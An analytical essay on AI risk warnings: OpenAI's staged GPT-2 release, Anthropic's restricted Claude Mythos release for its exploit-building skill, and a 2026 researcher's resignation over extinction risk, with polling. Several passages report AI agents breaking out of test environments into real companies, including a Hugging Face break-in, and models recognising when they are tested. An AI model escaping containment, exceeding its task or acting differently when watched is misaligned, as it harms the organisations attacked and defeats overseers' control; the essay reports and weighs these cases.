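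Beaumont and Rudis were right that the methods were old, and the NCSC found the same of the attacks in 2026. But if they meant that old methods gave little cause for concern, they were wrong, because cheaper and faster attacks can do more damage without new techniques, much as Mitchell had suggested. Anthropic also correctly predicted that many more attackers would adopt this way of working.

Two governments now give similar warnings, so readers no longer need to trust Anthropic to believe that AI-assisted attacks are a serious problem. The NCSC also found attackers using cheap open models, which gives some support to the worry about such models that LeCun dismissed. Neither fact shows whether Anthropic exaggerated in 2025, and its motives remain an open question.

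The objection about missing evidence is as strong as it was in 2025. The FBI's addresses can help a company find out whether somebody attacked it with ARTEX, but not whether GTG-1002 attacked it a year earlier. Anthropic has since published a wider study of misuse, covering 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of them used AI to write malicious software. The sample is much larger than one campaign, but it still includes only users whom Anthropic caught and whose behaviour Anthropic classified. The public still has only the company's word for the 80 to 90% figure and for most of the case against China.

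## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 (2019) and Claude Mythos (2026)

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the largest version of its language model GPT-2, and in April 2026 Anthropic declined to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. Each company said it feared people would misuse its model. Most outsiders could not try either model to see whether the fear was justified, just as they could not read Claude's logs from the 2025 spying campaign. Three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

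### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it sometimes described fires burning under water.

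In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2 rather than the full model. It called this decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI expected that some other groups could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

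The press commonly shortened this to "too dangerous to release", a phrase that the announcement does not contain. Some researchers mocked the decision. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was more polite, telling MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had adopted a staged release for its language model Grover, so he was objecting to the publicity rather than the caution. The publicity may also have done harm, since *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, linked some of the online talk about misusing GPT-2 to the media attention.

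OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of people in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples.

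The case for withholding the full model weakened over 2019. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. In another Cornell survey, people also found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, scoring them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which was not accurate enough to rely on alone. The company added that it could not know about every threat.

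### False alarm or rehearsal

OpenAI listed some possible misuses of GPT-2 and admitted that it might be overreacting. Strictly speaking, this was not a false alarm, because OpenAI never predicted a disaster by a particular date. The term better fits press reports that the model was simply too dangerous to release.

The November finding covers nine months in which the public did not have the full model, so it is weaker evidence of a false alarm than the record since then, when anybody could download it. No large disinformation campaign built on GPT-2 has come to light since November, which suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of this model.

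The delay can also be seen as practice for stronger models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that if there were none, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by outside scholars, describes releasing a small version first as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

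OpenAI described its decision to hold back GPT-2 as an experiment from the start, saying in the February 2019 announcement that it might serve as a case study. In November, the company said it had kept to its release schedule, even though others had released larger models, to give the field a "test case". Some of the worries came true with later models. By 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency was describing criminals who used AI to write phishing emails.

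But a company can rehearse with a harmless model, so treating GPT-2's delayed release as a rehearsal could excuse withholding almost any model. It also makes Etzioni's complaint more persuasive, since a rehearsal hardly needs worldwide publicity. I would not count GPT-2 as a success for forecasting.

As a precaution, though, holding back GPT-2 had few drawbacks, and it left a record that other developers could learn from. Another lesson came in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as an online service and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

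### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at hacking. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that could let an intruder in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, named the model's skill at developing exploits, which are working methods of using those flaws, as a primary motivation for the restriction.

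Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted maintainers of important software to fix its flaws first. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. By June the number of organisations with access had grown to about 150, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

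Anthropic published far more evidence of danger than OpenAI had. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the system card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it was not selling. The hacking results are in a separate account by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, they asked models to build exploits for flaws in Firefox that a newer version had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

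Mythos Preview found old flaws that people and automated tools had missed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was less alarming than it sounds, since Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. For some, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had exactly that text in April. Until the document is released, readers can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even real. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

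### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute ran the best early check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

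The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say how the model would perform against good defences. This confirms much of what Anthropic claimed about the model, but not the forecast that its spread could have severe consequences.

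Some sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests, and that its public release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the comparison flawed, because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and some tests were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index, which put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

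That index mostly measures the ability to build exploits. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just given away a lot of free computing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search.

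### Smaller models and the marketing charge

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tried to reproduce Anthropic's showcase discoveries with small, cheap models. His company, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic. Fort isolated the relevant code and asked eight models to look for a problem. All eight found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

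A large program may contain hundreds of thousands of files, so selecting the right piece of code for a model removes much of the difficulty. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, points out that the OpenBSD question also included a hint about where the problem was. It describes a harder test in which the security company Semgrep gave models the whole file and asked them to find vulnerabilities, and none identified either flaw.

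After a reader objected, Fort ran another check on the repaired FreeBSD code. Five of six models wrongly reported a flaw in at least one of three attempts, and three of them did so every time. A tool that flags safe code as often as dangerous code is of little use to a programmer. Fort published these results and said plainly that he had not shown that small models could find and exploit the flaws on their own. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, is much stronger than his experiments support.

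Later evidence better supports Fort's broader argument that a well-designed system of cheaper models can do much of the defensive work. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

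Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, a much larger program, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of them.

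The security writer Bruce Schneier also thought the publicity had worked too well. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier reportedly advises AISLE. He may be partly right about finding flaws, where the evidence is mixed, but his objection doesn't address the exploits that worried Anthropic most. The programmer Willison (2026), an independent observer, supported the restricted release in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

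Anthropic clearly gained publicity, and some of the organisations that used Claude Mythos for free might later pay for it, but it also gave up sales to everyone else. Neither fact shows how capable the model was. The GPT-2 case is a fair reason to be suspicious when a company says its model is too risky to release, but the evidence in the two cases differs. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write fluent text and guessed what people might do with it, whereas Anthropic measured the dangerous skill itself, and a government institute confirmed much of the result.

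### What became of the flaws

Finding flaws proved much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities that the model rated as serious in open-source software. About 91% of those checked were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Open-source code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

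By the same day, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all kinds and knew of repairs for 97, or 6%, according to a count that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of repairs for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The true share repaired is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

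*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck, found that the ledger listed only 202 repaired flaws, while the dashboard gave 421. Claude had also overrated the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings were real, because the ledger contained 245 withdrawn entries, more than the number repaired. However, the withdrawn entries were only 9% of the total of 2,736, about the share expected if Anthropic's claim were right. More withdrawals may follow, since maintainers had not finished with most of the other entries.

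Criminals seem to have made little use of the flaws. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that Project Glasswing had led to 126 published entries by August, with one confirmed attack. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found confirmed attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools of all kinds (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general.

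### Who can use Mythos now

On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public, 18 days after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards to do so. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the model, Claude Fable 5, as a safer version for the public, with safeguards against hacking and some biological questions. Its more permissive counterpart, Mythos 5, remained restricted. The new safeguards may have been ready by then, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had solved the problem or lowered its standard. A photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) said that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release", which is blunter than the company's wording.

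Three days later the US government issued an order citing national security, and Anthropic suspended all access to both models to comply, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government allowed some approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls by 1 July. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had never explained the controls. The order shows that officials were worried, but without an explanation it adds little to the evidence about the model.

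Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block hacking. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this programme. The British test of July 2026 showed why the filters matter. With them switched off, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
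|---|---|---|
| Evidence published at the start | Text samples, language test scores, a technical paper | Hacking test results, details of a few repaired flaws, hashes of others, a 244-page system card |
| Outside access | Smaller versions for everyone, larger ones for research partners | About 50 organisations at first and 150 by June, plus the UK AI Security Institute |
| What the company gained | Publicity and practice in staged release | Publicity, closer ties with large firms, possible later customers |
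| What it gave up | Full openness for nine months | General sales of the model, up to $100 million in free use, $4 million in donations |
| What happened later | Full release, with no strong evidence of misuse by then | Public release of a related model with safeguards, thousands of flaws reported, few known repairs |

### Judging a precaution that worked

If a company withholds a model and nothing terrible happens, readers can't tell from that alone whether the model was harmless or withholding it prevented harm.

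A year without a disaster is only weak evidence that a restricted model is harmless. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A dangerous model has an 80% chance of causing a visible disaster within a year if everyone can use it, but only an 8% chance if the company restricts it. A harmless model never causes one. If the model is public and a year passes without a disaster, the observer should lower the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to about 17%. If the model is restricted, the observer should lower it only to about 48%.

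People who ridicule a warning because nothing happened may be relying on almost no evidence. But the same lack of evidence protects a company that exaggerates, since it can take credit for every disaster that does not occur. Telling a sound warning from an exaggerated one requires evidence beyond the absence of a disaster.

Lifting the restrictions on a model can provide some evidence of whether it was as dangerous as feared. The full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 was a fairly clean test, because little had changed to protect anyone from it. Mythos is harder to judge this way because the public version has safeguards and defenders have had months to prepare. A better test will come when somebody releases an equally capable model without safeguards, although other defences may also have improved by then.

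Researchers can also track individual flaws that Mythos found. If attackers use one to break into computers without the repair, while repaired computers stay safe, the flaw was dangerous and the repair worked. They can also check whether other people found the same flaws independently. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If other people often find the same flaws, attackers probably can too, which makes early repair more urgent but Mythos less exceptional.

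Only 12% of the reported open-source flaws are known to have been repaired, so Project Glasswing can explain only part of the lack of attacks on open-source software. Keeping the model from criminals may have helped more, as may keeping the details of the flaws secret. Criminals also may not have needed new flaws. Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-assisted attacks in the first half of the year added to existing methods, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the attacks it was seeing used old weaknesses.

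Companies could make their warnings easier to judge by stating in advance which harms they expect from an unrestricted model, and by what date. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this in its announcement. The 2021 survey of foundation models proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who receives early access. Testers chosen by such a board would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and sceptics such as Stenberg or Schneier would no longer have to rely on testers chosen by the company.

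## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the extinction warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Five days later the first of his seven posts had 169 million views, and Anthropic's chief executive had told CNN that he mostly agreed. Reporters could ask the US Air Force whether the drone simulation had taken place, but nobody could tell them whether the human extinction Coxon warned of would happen.

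### From the posts to Amodei's reply

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and can build its own successors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

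*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reprints two of Coxon's posts. In one, he predicted systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". In the other, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and added that this "is not a marketing stunt".

Current Anthropic employees quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

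On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. The blogger compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

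Other researchers had said much the same as Coxon but attracted far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. The blogger attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points instead to the public's growing dislike of data centres and to the way repetition can make a popular claim seem more plausible. There was also some planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before the posts, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to spread the word. Lambert considers this normal practice and thinks nobody expected the posts to spread so widely.

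These explanations could all be partly right, but none of them bears on whether Coxon's warning is true. Lichtenberg notes that this kind of repetition amplifies true warnings as readily as false ones. The view count can also include the same person several times, which Lichtenberg obscures by writing of "over 100 million accounts".

### What Coxon could know

Coxon had worked with the people he described, so his statement about their beliefs is testimony, and they can confirm or deny it. Hubinger confirmed that it was true of him. Marks's remark about senior staff concerns other people's beliefs, but an anonymous survey could check it. Lambert, who thinks extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, accepts that many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. People who fear AI may be more likely to join a safety team, which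 would make their agreement less surprising.

The suspicion that Coxon was advertising for Anthropic fits the facts poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still has a stake in OpenAI, but accusing a company of recklessness is unlikely to raise its value.

Coxon offered much less evidence of wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His charge that neither company was acting responsibly therefore seems to depend on his view that the race itself is irresponsible, which outsiders can judge about as well as he can.

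He had some direct knowledge of present models. He said that models knowing when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which is consistent with published experiments, including Anthropic's own from 2025.

His prediction about the end of the decade is different, because working inside an AI company doesn't show anyone what will happen by 2030. A researcher there may see a new model months before the public does, which probably helps in guessing what the next one will do. Readers who learn that insiders fear extinction can easily mistake a report of what insiders believe for secret information about extinction.

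### What "more than 10%" means

Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly someone expects something to happen. Philosophers often explain such numbers through betting. A person who puts the chance of rain at 10% should think it fair to stake £1 on rain to win £9. A bet on human extinction can only be hypothetical, because nobody could collect the winnings.

His post did not explain how he reached the figure. One common method is to split a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 50% chance that its makers fail to align it, and a 35% chance that an unaligned system kills everyone. The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.35, or 10.5%. A second forecaster who chooses 30%, 20% and 10% gets 0.6%. No existing experiment can establish which set of inputs is right.

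Another method is to start from how often similar things have happened, as insurers can do for house fires. But ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. A forecaster may also skip both methods and report a general feeling, and readers can't tell from the number alone which he did.

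Asking many experts doesn't remove the difficulty. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about people losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Either the wording influenced the answers, or they were too noisy for a five-point difference to mean much.

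A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days has done well if it rains on about ten of them. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be alive to check them afterwards. Survival would also be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and one who gives 0.1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the observer should favour the second, but only by about 53 to 47, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%.

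"More than 10%" is even harder to test, because it covers both 11% and 90%. The two warnings also have different deadlines. Coxon's "end of the decade" probably means 2030, and he gave no probability, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. The summary of the paddo post merges the two warnings into "over 10% this decade".

Researchers can make more progress on the inputs to estimates of extinction risk. They can measure whether current models evade controls and how much AI speeds up AI research. They can also test whether methods of aligning a weaker model still work on a stronger one. The results can't produce a reliable probability of extinction, but they can suggest that some people's inputs are too high or too low.

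### The critics and the replies

The science writer Philip Ball thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blamed the media for failing to question them. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) describes a CNN interview in which Coxon was asked how AI might wipe people out. He cited a recent test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball thought the interviewer should have answered, "so that's it? That's all you've got?" He also wrote that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work".

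His complaint about the interviewers is fair, since "How did you get that number?" is an obvious question. His remark about probabilities is less fair, because people can have reasonable personal probabilities for events that have never happened, although these look the same as unreasonable ones.

Ball's article also argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Lambert argues this more carefully. He writes that many AI insiders "have been right again and again" about what the technology could do, and that they forecast it better than he did. But he thinks an almost religious atmosphere at the big companies, especially Anthropic, distorts their staff's judgement, and that past success doesn't guarantee the next forecast will be right. On this view, insiders could accurately predict what next year's model will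 do but still misjudge whether it will kill anyone.

By October Ball had concluded that the argument was about framing. His second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, contends that the industry imposed the extinction story on everybody else. The industry has helped to spread the story, but it didn't invent it, as Ball's own examples show. He cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and who told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

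In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, David Strom (2026), a columnist for the conservative site Hot Air, calls the warnings a play to create an "industry cartel" that would control the market and rescue AI companies from financial collapse. He has a point about incentives, since an agreement among rivals to slow down would reduce competition whatever its purpose, and Amodei's proposal deserves close examination for that reason. But the cartel theory does not explain Coxon's actions well, because he gave up his shares and wanted stricter measures than his former employer did.

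In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of the British campaign group Pull the Plug, freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) accuses reporters of repeating numbers without asking for evidence. "We all love a nice round number," he writes. He calls the warnings criti-hype and fears that they leave the public unable to recognise a real emergency. Jones himself reports Hubinger's "greater than 10%" as simply 10%.

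Jones also writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. Lambert's position is more useful because he accepts that AI tools already contribute heavily to AI research. He expects the gains to be "lossy", since people still have to make decisions and allocate resources, and models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning. How far the improvements build on one another remains an open question.

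The computer scientist Cal Newport tried to separate the present danger from the speculative one in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He attributes the present danger to a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. He thinks these agents will cause harm but doubts that they can become superintelligent, and he wants companies to stop developing them. His title exaggerates more than anything in Hubinger's post, which warned of a catastrophe but threatened nobody. Newport also reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, had called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Careless companies may deserve a boycott even if the extinction warnings are wrong.

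Defenders of the warnings mainly cited the summer's break-ins. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. One of Lambert's readers argued that the Hugging Face attack already showed a risk of losing control, even without self-improvement, and that a system that faithfully pursues its task is still dangerous if somebody gives it a bad one. On the other side, Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

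These accounts are compatible. The break-ins are good evidence that poorly supervised agents will cross limits to finish a task and that companies are supervising their agents poorly, but they are weak evidence about extinction, which would also require far more capable systems, a lasting failure to stop them and some means of killing everyone.

Forlini (2026) made the more practical objection in Fortune that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban and urged other researchers to demand different conditions, but neither gives ordinary readers much to do.

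### What the polls found

Public First conducted the first large poll after the posts for Politico, questioning 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

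About half of those polled said AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) concluded that the public was largely "buying" what the leaders said. Its title goes further than the poll, which measured how large people thought the risk was, not how frightened they felt.

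People can also believe that someone is sincere without trusting them. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

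Most polls found that Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of people in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. At the end of the month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

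Support for a complete halt depended on which other options a poll offered. In Politico's poll, 48% favored a pause and 31% favored continued development. Quinnipiac University offered four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

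### Before and after the posts

Two earlier polls also asked about extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran one in April 2023, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported another for the magazine The Argument three months before Coxon resigned. The September polls seem to show a huge rise in alarm since these two.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
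|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years, or within 50? | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
| Jain, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Likely: 27% |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | At least moderate: 63% |
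| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat concerned: 73% |

The questions themselves could explain much of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 12% would probably tell The Argument that it was unlikely, Politico that the risk was moderate or significant, and Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Hubinger himself might answer this way. "Concerned" is especially hard to interpret because it can express how probable an outcome seems or just how terrible it would be.

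Poll questions asked more than once are better evidence, and they show a smaller change. In March 2026, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In September the figure was 53%. Opinion on this question had therefore worsened before Coxon's resignation and barely changed afterwards, though the question was about harm in daily life rather than extinction.

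In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A warning that frightened everyone equally would not explain this difference. Party politics may have contributed, since President Trump has dismissed the warnings, but the percentages alone can't establish the cause.

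Even a sharp jump in September would be hard to attribute to Coxon. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, the same month that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. Lichtenberg dates the turn against data centres to February and March. Amodei's essay, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed, came out the day before Politico's poll began. To isolate the effect of the posts, a pollster would have needed to show them to a random half of a sample, or at least ask the same people the same question just before and just after 8 September.

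It is also unclear whether the posts made AI matter more to voters. In June, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and nearly all of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. Jain's claim in the title that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because people can care about more than two issues. The AP-NORC poll found wide support for keeping AI under human control, but respondents were not asked to weigh that against the cost of living.

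## How the stories changed as they spread

In some cases, reporters dropped a condition that the source had stated plainly, and in others they accurately repeated a claim that was already too strong. The table compares the strongest claim in each source with the claim in headlines and retellings.

| Case and first source | Strongest claim in the source | Claim as it spread | Who corrected it | How long it took |
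|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots, 2017: research paper | The bots drifted away from human language | Engineers panicked and shut them down | Fact-checkers and reporters | Corrected the same year, but still circulating in 2026 |
| GPT-2, 2019: OpenAI's announcement | People could misuse the model | The model is too dangerous to release | OpenAI, in part, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse | Nine months |
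| Drone, 2023: write-up of a colonel's talk | A drone in a simulation killed its operator | The same, sometimes without the simulation | The US Air Force, then the colonel | Seven days |
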